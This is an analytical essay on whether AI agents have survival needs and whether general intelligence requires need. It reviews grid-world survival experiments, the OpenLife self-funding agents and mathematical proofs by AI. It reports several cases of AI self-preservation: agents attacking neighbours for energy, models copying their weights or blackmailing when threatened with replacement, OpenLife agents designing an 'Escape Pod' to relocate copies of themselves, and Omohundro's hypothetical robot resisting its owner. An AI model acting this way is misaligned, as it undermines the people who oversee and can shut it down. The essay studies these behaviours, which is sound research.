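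Self-preserving behaviour can be both imitated and instrumental, because imitation explains where the behaviour came from, not what it now serves. A model could learn from human writing that people look after themselves in order to finish things, and then do the same to finish its own tasks. So evidence of imitation doesn't rule out an instrumental goal, but it does make it harder to infer a need from the behaviour alone, because a model with no needs could have learned to act like people who have them.

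### Two starving agents and a poisoned path

In the most direct test so far, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by eight language models in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. At each step, an agent received a text description of its surroundings and energy level, and replied with its next action. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source gave an agent 50. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

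The agents were not told to survive, but they were told that an agent would "die" if its energy fell below zero and that agents could "attack and kill" one another. Each agent also saw the names of its parent and descendants, and had to describe its "thoughts and feelings" before acting. A model trained on human writing has many examples to draw on when continuing a scene like this.

When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being instructed to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Most reproduced when they had little more than the required 150 units of energy, which left them with almost none. An agent acting only to preserve itself would have kept the energy. In a larger simulation with several kinds of action, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents frequently tried to reproduce and shared very little.

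Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents next to each other, with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of these trials. When they added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent. In a separate experiment, agents had to fetch treasure from the north, and the instructions warned that the only way there crossed a poison zone that would soon kill them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked, shared energy or set out through the poison.

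| Model | Attacked | Attacked in "game" | Shared | Shared in "game" | Entered poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
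| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

These percentages look more precise than they are. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every figure is a multiple of a sixth, and the reported spreads fit six trials per condition. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared 0.333 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches one trial with two gifts and five with none. So GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials out of six, and in one out of six when told it was a game. If the extra sentence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The paper also contradicts itself about Gemini 2.5 Flash, since its text says the model stopped attacking only in the default version.

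GPT-4o's change fits the imitation explanation, which predicts that the model will respond to how its situation is described. Masumori and Ikegami instead take the change as a sign that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, and that it stopped when it no longer took the threat seriously. This is reasonable, since people behave differently in games, but the threat was no more real in the default version. In both versions the model ran on a company's servers, and "death" meant that a program removed an entry from a list. The agents also had no task in these trials, so survival wasn't a means to an assigned goal. Later in the paper, Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to the survival reasoning in human text.

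The behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the word "kill". In preliminary trials, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and got similar results. A more informative test would be to have agents with no energy "go home" instead of dying, and keep everything else the same. If the imitation explanation is right, there should be fewer attacks.

The poison experiment is easier to explain instrumentally. Three models that always went north on a safe path did so in only a third of trials when the path was poisoned, and Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these models put survival before their task. But an agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure. The models that always entered the poison advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they died partway. The models that turned back may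 have done so because the task appeared impossible. To separate survival from the task, the instructions would have to guarantee that an agent could reach the treasure before it died.

### Simulations with newer models

There seems to be no direct replication with models from 2026, but several studies are similar. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could work, vote, make friends and commit crimes. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, agents had to take certain actions to get the energy they needed to survive. All ten agents survived in the towns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and none survived in those run by Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The company ran each town several times and says the general pattern stayed the same, though its detailed figures come from a single run.

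The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, all died within a week because they failed to take actions related to survival. Masumori and Ikegami had concluded that training on human text embeds survival habits in models generally. The GPT-5-mini result is evidence against that conclusion, unless the agents were trying to survive but did it badly.

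Claude models are not always generous, either. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid where each had to use up some food every turn, and they attacked often. In two runs where each agent used only 2 units of food a turn, the agents made 76 and 85 attacks, and only three or four were still alive at the end. Attacks made up about 12 per cent of actions at that level and about 9 per cent when each agent used 7 units a turn. If the agents were attacking to survive, we would expect attacks to become more common as food became harder to find. But Pasichnyk ran most settings only once, so small differences between them mean little.

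*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) reports an experiment on how much a stated goal affects self-preservation in five small language models. A model used 0.015 × T × √S units of energy to write T tokens (words or pieces of words), where S is its size in billions of weights. A thousand tokens used about 30 units for a model with 4 billion weights and about 45 for one with 9 billion. Models earned energy by answering exam questions correctly, shut down when they ran out, and could restart only if another model gave them energy.

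All the models had instructions to stay active. In the main experiment, none of them gave energy away when they also had the goal of maximising their own. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, some did. One of the smallest models, Gemma4-E4B, used 29 per cent of its actions to donate energy and ran out itself in two of five runs, which had never happened under the individual goal.

A drive to survive doesn't look much like a need if rewriting one sentence removes it. The donations weren't good instrumental reasoning either, because nearly all of them went to the two largest models, which earned back only 45 and 36 per cent of the energy they used. Reviving them reduced the total that the donors were supposed to maximise. Perhaps the donors miscalculated or behaved as helpful colleagues do in human writing. Hansen and colleagues also let the models spend 10 units to make a question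 worthless to everyone else. Only one model did this, four times, and only under the selfish goal.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which some models tried to copy their own weights or resorted to blackmail when they faced a threat such as replacement.

### Agents that had to pay their own way

In all these simulations, an agent's energy was a number unconnected to what kept the model running. Masumori and Ikegami later joined a project that used real money. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one that ran locally. Each agent had a long-term memory, could use online services and woke up at regular intervals. Every call to a model reduced a budget, and running out of money counted as death. The project aimed to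 give the agents something like the precariousness of living things.

The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, which ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a collection of essays that an agent called sami had written and put on sale. The agent noticed the sale about a day later.

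Frequent waking was the most urgent threat to sami's budget. At first the agent woke every five minutes, even at night, and spent most of its daily money on waking and going back to sleep. It wrote a diary before each sleep and had to read it at each waking to find out who it was. The researchers solved the problem by lengthening the interval. Sami then rewrote the file that describes its identity, addressing it to "the next self who wakes up". This response is striking, but the researchers' change is what saved the money. They later let the agents set the interval themselves.

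The agents also became more active without prompting, which seems to be the result most relevant to purpose. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages were rare at first but later became the majority. However, the steep rise came after the researchers changed the agents' standing instructions in late April. They removed default text that described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and instructed it not to pursue self-preservation, resources or power. Instead, they told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the records that the agents read.

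Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate emergence from the effects of this change. They gave the agents a new description to follow as well as removing a possible obstacle, and a model that had learned to imitate people would probably act more like a living thing after being told it was one. They also acknowledge that the agents could learn about the project online and sometimes discussed it. A better test would give some agents the default text, some the new description and some neither, and keep everything else the same.

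OpenLife's budget was closer to a need than the energy in the grid world, because running the models cost real money and the agents would have stopped without it. But stopping didn't have to be permanent, since the researchers could top up the account and restart an agent from its files. The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" procedure, in which the group would first agree that an agent's host computer had failed, and an encrypted copy of the agent would then move elsewhere.

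Unlike the grid-world models, which showed survival behaviour without a need, OpenLife's agents had something more like a need, but their behaviour didn't meet it. Part of the trouble was external, because websites require phone numbers and proof that a user is human. But Masumori and colleagues also report that models that competently solve the problems people give them are much worse at finding and solving the problems that matter for their own persistence. An animal that couldn't look for food would starve, but these agents continued because people wanted to keep watching them.

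### What follows for risk

Omohundro's argument challenges Heylighen's view that AI systems won't seek power, since a chess robot that never had to compete to survive could still have a reason to take resources and resist its owner. Heylighen replies that a system can't be both intelligent enough to be dangerous and ruled by a single fixed goal. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, for example, it would have to consider everything from termites to sunspots, and every way of dealing with each. Language models avoid this endless search by choosing steps that seem plausible in context, and the human values in their training text affect what seems plausible. He therefore argues that a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material.

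This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could work out how to remove every possible obstacle. But self-protection doesn't require that. The chess robot only has to notice one obvious obstacle. It doesn't need a single overriding goal either. A person who cares about many things still sets an alarm when she has an early train to catch.

Heylighen's appeal to plausibility also supports the opposite conclusion. Trying to stay alive is one of the most plausible things a character can do, and in a story about two starving strangers, it is plausible that one would attack the other for food. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs by training models to refuse them. That may be true, but the protection would then come from the training rather than from the model's lack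 of needs.

Omohundro's conclusion also depends on what else the system values, because c includes any loss on those things. Suppose the chess robot counts disobeying its owner as a loss of 50 points. Barricading the door would then lose it 55 points instead of 5, which is more than the 20 it would gain. But if it had 1,000 games left, pV would be 200, and it would barricade the door anyway. A fixed penalty for disobedience works only while pV is smaller than c. Omohundro's argument implies that a designer can't rely on a harmless goal to make a machine harmless, not that every capable machine will fight its owner. He presented it as a reason to design such systems very carefully.

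The right precautions depend on why a model resists shutdown. If it is imitating people, developers can train it on different examples or give it a different role, though the behaviour may return in a story they didn't anticipate. If it is trying to finish a task, they can give it shorter tasks or arrange for another system to complete the work. If it has to secure its own upkeep, the obvious precaution is not to build it that way. Current models' preferences about their own shutdown are mostly incoherent, which suggests that they have no stable concern for their own upkeep.

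Ali Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks the third kind of system is the more immediate danger. He agrees with Heylighen that current machines pursue only goals that people assign, and that intelligence by itself doesn't motivate anything. He worries about agency in the biological sense, meaning the ability to capture energy, maintain oneself and reproduce. Evolution produced this long before intelligence, and bacteria kill a great many people without having minds. Hossaini mentions a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if a machine like that could also make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species, and do widespread harm without being very intelligent.

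Hossaini is right that a machine doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous, and that people who worry only about superintelligence could overlook this. It is less clear that such machines will exist soon. A bacterium can build another bacterium out of sugar and a few other simple chemicals, while a robot needs motors and computer chips that only factories can make. Software spreads more easily because the hardware already exists, but he notes that, as far as anyone knows, computer viruses don't mutate spontaneously.

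His comparison also leaves out the danger Omohundro describes, which starts with an assigned goal and requires no metabolism. This omission matters for his proposed rules, which would ban machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings and require audits of digital systems' energy use for signs of unexpected agency. Taken literally, the ban would cover a solar-powered lawnmower that can't reproduce, but not a language-model agent that pays for computing time with somebody else's credit card. An energy audit could easily miss that agent as well, because a calculation in a data centre uses about the same electricity whoever pays for it.

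## Whether general intelligence depends on need

Critics who think that intelligence requires need mostly argue from the problem of relevance. Any situation contains countless facts, and few of them matter to what a person is trying to do. People usually notice those few without going through the rest. The critics argue that people can do this only because something is at stake for them, so a machine that needs nothing could never cope with an open-ended world.

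### A robot, a battery and a bomb

The problem is also called the frame problem, a name that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave in 1969 to a narrower difficulty in logic. Programmers had to specify what each action changes and what it leaves alone. For example, painting a box changes its colour but not its position. With 20 actions and 50 properties, that could take nearly 1,000 statements, most of them about properties that stay the same. Logicians later found compact ways to handle this, but a broader problem remained.

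Dennett illustrated the broader problem in a 1984 essay, *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has that information yet fails to infer that the bomb will come out with the wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out what follows from its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can also label consequences as irrelevant, but the bomb goes off while it is still labelling thousands of them.

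Even in well-defined domains, there can be too many possibilities for any computer to check them all. Heylighen calculates that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

Dennett's story is a problem for the critics, because his robots need the battery and still fail to save it. The first robot's only task is to look after itself. A need gives a system a reason to find out which facts matter, but it doesn't identify those facts.

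### From needs to forecasts

Dreyfus gave the example of a program that bets on horse races. It could use each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do quite well. But the winner could also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A human gambler may not know these facts either, but would see that they mattered if they came up. We could give the program facts about allergies and quarrels, but then it would have to search those facts for the relevant ones. Rules for relevance would need further rules about when to apply them. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their needs shape the situation before they start to reason about it.

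The horse race suggests a gap in that argument. A gambler who needs the money and one who bets matchsticks for fun can both see why an allergy matters, because both know about horses and illness and both want to pick the winner. A critic could answer that needs shaped their experience, since animals evolved senses that pick out food and danger. But then it is evolution and learning that tune the senses, which leaves open whether training could tune a machine in a similar way.

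In 1972 Dreyfus expected computers to handle games and problems with simple, complete rules. He thought digital computers could not handle activities without such rules, including translating ordinary language and recognising varied, distorted patterns.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave the argument a biological form in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A mug that holds coffee can also hold a door open or trap a wasp, but we can't deduce those uses from the fact that it holds coffee. They say that an algorithm works only with possibilities somebody has defined, so only organisms can discover new uses. They conclude that true artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not achievable within the current algorithmic approach to AI.

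Jaeger later listed seven marks of general intelligence. He thought we could formalise reasoning, problem solving and the kind of learning that we can state in explicit propositions. He thought we couldn't properly formalise the other four, which are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. He saw very little progress on those four since the 1950s and no realistic prospect of more soon. He predicted that no language model would ever set its own goals, and wrote that algorithms might outdo people at particular tasks but would not surpass them in general intelligence.

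### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighbours one unit apart gives about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid gives more. On a grid of whole numbers, each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away, such as the points 3 across and 4 up, or 5 across. If we shrink this grid by a factor of 5, those distances become one unit, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Other distances give more neighbours but need bigger grids. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids: if the number of pairs grows as a power of *n*, the power must approach 1.

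An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. It showed that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large values of *n* for which *n* points can be arranged in the plane with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then used another AI tool to help improve the write-up.

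The difficulty was partly in finding the relevant mathematics, because the model had all of mathematics to draw on and most of it was no use. The grid points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, so one could try replacing them with richer systems called number fields. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, explains that this looked unpromising because the natural approach, fixing one number field and letting the points spread further out, only gives Erdős's bound again. This happens whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The model's reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look," and the model instead kept the range fixed and used a sequence of ever more complicated fields.

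Human experts had either not thought to look for a counterexample or given up on finding one. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and considered fields of increasing complexity, but found the idea too daunting. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that the model went quickly through a vast array of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

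Alon and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find the proof, starting with "look for a counterexample". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable group of experts would have found one with a similar effort, though they had no particular reason to try. She also points out that a single success doesn't show how often AI has produced wrong proofs. These points narrow the gap between what the model did and what the best mathematicians could have done, but the model still found the relevant tools among a huge number of irrelevant ones, which the critics thought a system without needs could not do.

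### The Riemann hypothesis and day-long tasks

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after comparing its statement of the hypothesis with the standard one and running several independently written checkers.

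Here a person helped find what was relevant. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he directed the search towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to try it. Claude then went much further than he had. At one point the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have length √*X*, so a sum of length one million would need 1,000 links. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish mathematicians.

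*Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Riemann proof is more famous, but the unit distance result is better evidence that a model can work out its own approach to a problem.

Mathematics still relies on exact definitions, and Jaeger had already granted that we can formalise reasoning and problem solving. Software work is somewhat messier. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, meaning that a model completes, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure on METR's tasks had been about an hour. Someone doing such a task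 has to keep deciding which file to open, which error message to ignore and when to abandon an approach, so a program that behaved like Dennett's second or third robot would never finish.

### Which forecasts failed

Digital computers now translate ordinary language and recognise distorted patterns, contrary to Dreyfus's forecast. He borrowed an example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, "The box was in the pen", which was supposed to defeat translation programs because they would have to work out that "pen" meant a playpen and not something to write with. Language models routinely handle such sentences. His narrower claim, that nobody would achieve this by writing explicit rules, has held up well, since the successful systems learned from examples.

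Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman were wrong that only organisms can discover new uses for things. The unit distance proof relies on infinite class field towers, sequences of number fields that mathematicians had already used to design codes and pack spheres. Nobody had listed counting distances in the plane among their uses. The three could reply that they meant physical objects in an open world, but their argument that uses can't be listed in advance also applies to mathematical tools. It shows that an algorithm can't begin with a complete list of uses, but it doesn't rule out the algorithm finding a new one when it has a problem to solve.

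Jaeger's forecast of no early progress was wrong about common sense, ambiguity and new representations. He wrote that an algorithm cannot switch frames because it has only one. But an algorithm did change frames, by any ordinary standard, when it kept the range fixed and varied the field, since everyone had been inclined to do the opposite. His forecast that language models would not set their own goals still holds in the sense he intended, because people still set the tasks. We also don't yet know whether algorithms will surpass people in general intelligence, though the evidence of 2026 makes his confident "no" look much weaker.

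He could say that the models only mimic these abilities, and that real common sense or a real grasp of ambiguity requires meaning, which an algorithm lacks. This may be a serious claim about understanding. But if a correct translation or an original proof counts as mimicry, no performance could prove him wrong, and the claim gives no reason to expect machines to fail at any task.

### Borrowed relevance

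Heylighen accepts that values make relevance possible. In his view they act as filters, so a hungry animal looks for food without first making a neutral survey of its surroundings. He says language models succeed because they have learned the filters of the people who wrote their training text.

A model with a 10,000-word vocabulary writes a 500-word answer by scoring every word in that vocabulary at each step. This takes 5 million scores, whereas there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers to compare. Each score depends on the whole conversation, through a mechanism called attention that gives more weight to the earlier words most relevant to the next one. If someone asks how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase, the sofa's width will affect the answer much more than its colour. People who write about moving furniture mention widths because they have wanted to avoid getting stuck.

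On this explanation, the model's sense of relevance would still come from creatures with needs. This supports only a weaker version of the critics' thesis, that somebody must have had needs, though not necessarily the model. A robot could use a map drawn by thirsty travellers to find every well in a desert without ever being thirsty. Accepting the weaker thesis would be a concession for Dreyfus and Jaeger, but not for Heylighen.

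Even the weaker thesis may be too strong. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero had learned which moves were worth considering by training with the objective of winning, without drawing on anyone's writing or needs.

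The unit distance result doesn't fit the idea that models simply borrow their sense of relevance from human texts either. Mathematicians' writing supplied the tools, but it mostly suggested that the conjecture was true. A model that had only absorbed mathematicians' sense of what was promising would presumably have tried to prove the conjecture, but this model used most of its reasoning to look for a counterexample. Developers commonly train such models on many problems with checkable answers, which rewards any approach that works, popular or not. That training could have given this model a sense of relevance that partly differed from the one in its texts.

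People with needs chose these objectives, but it doesn't follow that a system must have needs of its own to pursue them. Bridges stand up without having needs, even though people with needs chose their shapes.

The critics' better reply is that an objective can replace a need only where somebody has defined success, as with checkmate in chess or proof in mathematics. Much of what people do has no such test, and sometimes the hard part is deciding what to attempt.

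### Who chose the problems

People chose the problems in all the mathematical cases. Erdős posed the unit distance problem and later offered $500 for an answer, and OpenAI gave it to the model. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, reported in August, in which a staff member told Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but while working on this assigned task it unexpectedly made progress on a related question, about what fraction of certain numbers satisfy the hypothesis.

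Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians in Alon and colleagues, says that a mathematician follows personal curiosity to a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI ended its announcement by saying that people choose the problems that matter and decide what to pursue next.

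Some systems set their own direction within a problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of AI agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that worked on the unit distance problem after OpenAI's result. Over 15 rounds, the agents recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to decide what to investigate next. They arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. Their choices about what to investigate were instrumental goals, since each served a problem that the researchers had picked and already knew to be soluble.

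Choosing a problem well also takes a sense of which problems are within reach. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05 per cent chance of being solved within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters on the site Metaculus also did poorly. Just before the announcement, they expected a proof in about 2035.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Heylighen similarly cites early results in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

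Training offers a more ordinary explanation for the gap than the lack of needs, which critics could blame. Developers can score a million proofs automatically, but they can't do the same for a million research proposals, some of which would take ten years to show results. If the gap closed once developers found better ways to score open-ended work, the critics' explanation would be wrong. Critics would have their first strong evidence if the gap persisted despite good scoring and closed only for systems that had to maintain themselves. The agents in OpenLife had something like a need and were still poor at finding the problems that mattered for their own persistence, which is weak evidence against the critics' explanation.

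### Curiosity as a reward

Engineers have tried to make machines choose what to do by rewarding them for being surprised. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a video-game agent that tried to predict what would follow from each of its actions. Its reward was

r = (η/2) × ‖predicted − actual‖²

where the predicted and actual outcomes are lists of numbers that summarise the next screen, the double bars give the distance between the two lists, and η is a constant that the engineers chose. Suppose η is 0.2, the agent predicts (1, 0) and the outcome is (1, 3). The distance is 3, so the reward is 0.1 × 9, or 0.9. After a few more visits it predicts (1, 2.9), and the reward falls to 0.001. The agent does better by going somewhere new.

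In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent rewarded only for finding surprises learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, though nothing rewarded it for staying alive. Pathak and colleagues suggested that an agent that keeps dying sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being surprising. On that explanation, the agent avoided death to satisfy its curiosity, which reverses the critics' view that animals are curious because they have to stay alive.

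Surprise is a poor guide to what is worth doing. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze with an agent that was rewarded for seeing things it hadn't predicted. The agent could switch the television to a random channel. It could never predict the next picture, so changing the channel kept producing rewards, and the agent took far longer to learn the way out.

Researchers on "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and choose which to practise, try to avoid this by rewarding learning progress instead. The word has a weaker meaning here than in Heylighen's work, where an autotelic being forms goals from its own values. In 2019 Cédric Colas and colleagues described a simulated robot arm that tracked its success rate at several kinds of task and mostly practised those where the rate was changing. If its success at stacking blocks had risen from 20 to 35 per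 cent while its success at pushing them stayed at 98, it would favour stacking. It would mostly ignore a block it could never reach, because its success rate would stay at zero. If a fault made it worse at pushing, that rate would change and it would practise pushing again.

Such an agent adds to its own goals and acts without a request, so it does better than the cleaning robot on two of the four questions about mechanisms. But the engineers still chose learning progress as the standard, and the agent loses nothing by failing. Learning progress also doesn't measure whether something is worth learning, since an agent could improve steadily for years at balancing spoons. Mathematicians value a problem partly for the further work its solution would make possible, and in Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom judges the unit distance proof by whether it has taught people something new about the subject.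 Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories as well as solving problems.

Even if he is wrong, it wouldn't follow that need is what's missing. Alpöge didn't need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since he would have gone on living without one. He worked on it because he cared about it, which is a desire rather than a need. Perhaps only creatures that evolved to meet needs come to care about things like prime numbers, but a mathematician's skill at choosing problems is no evidence for that.
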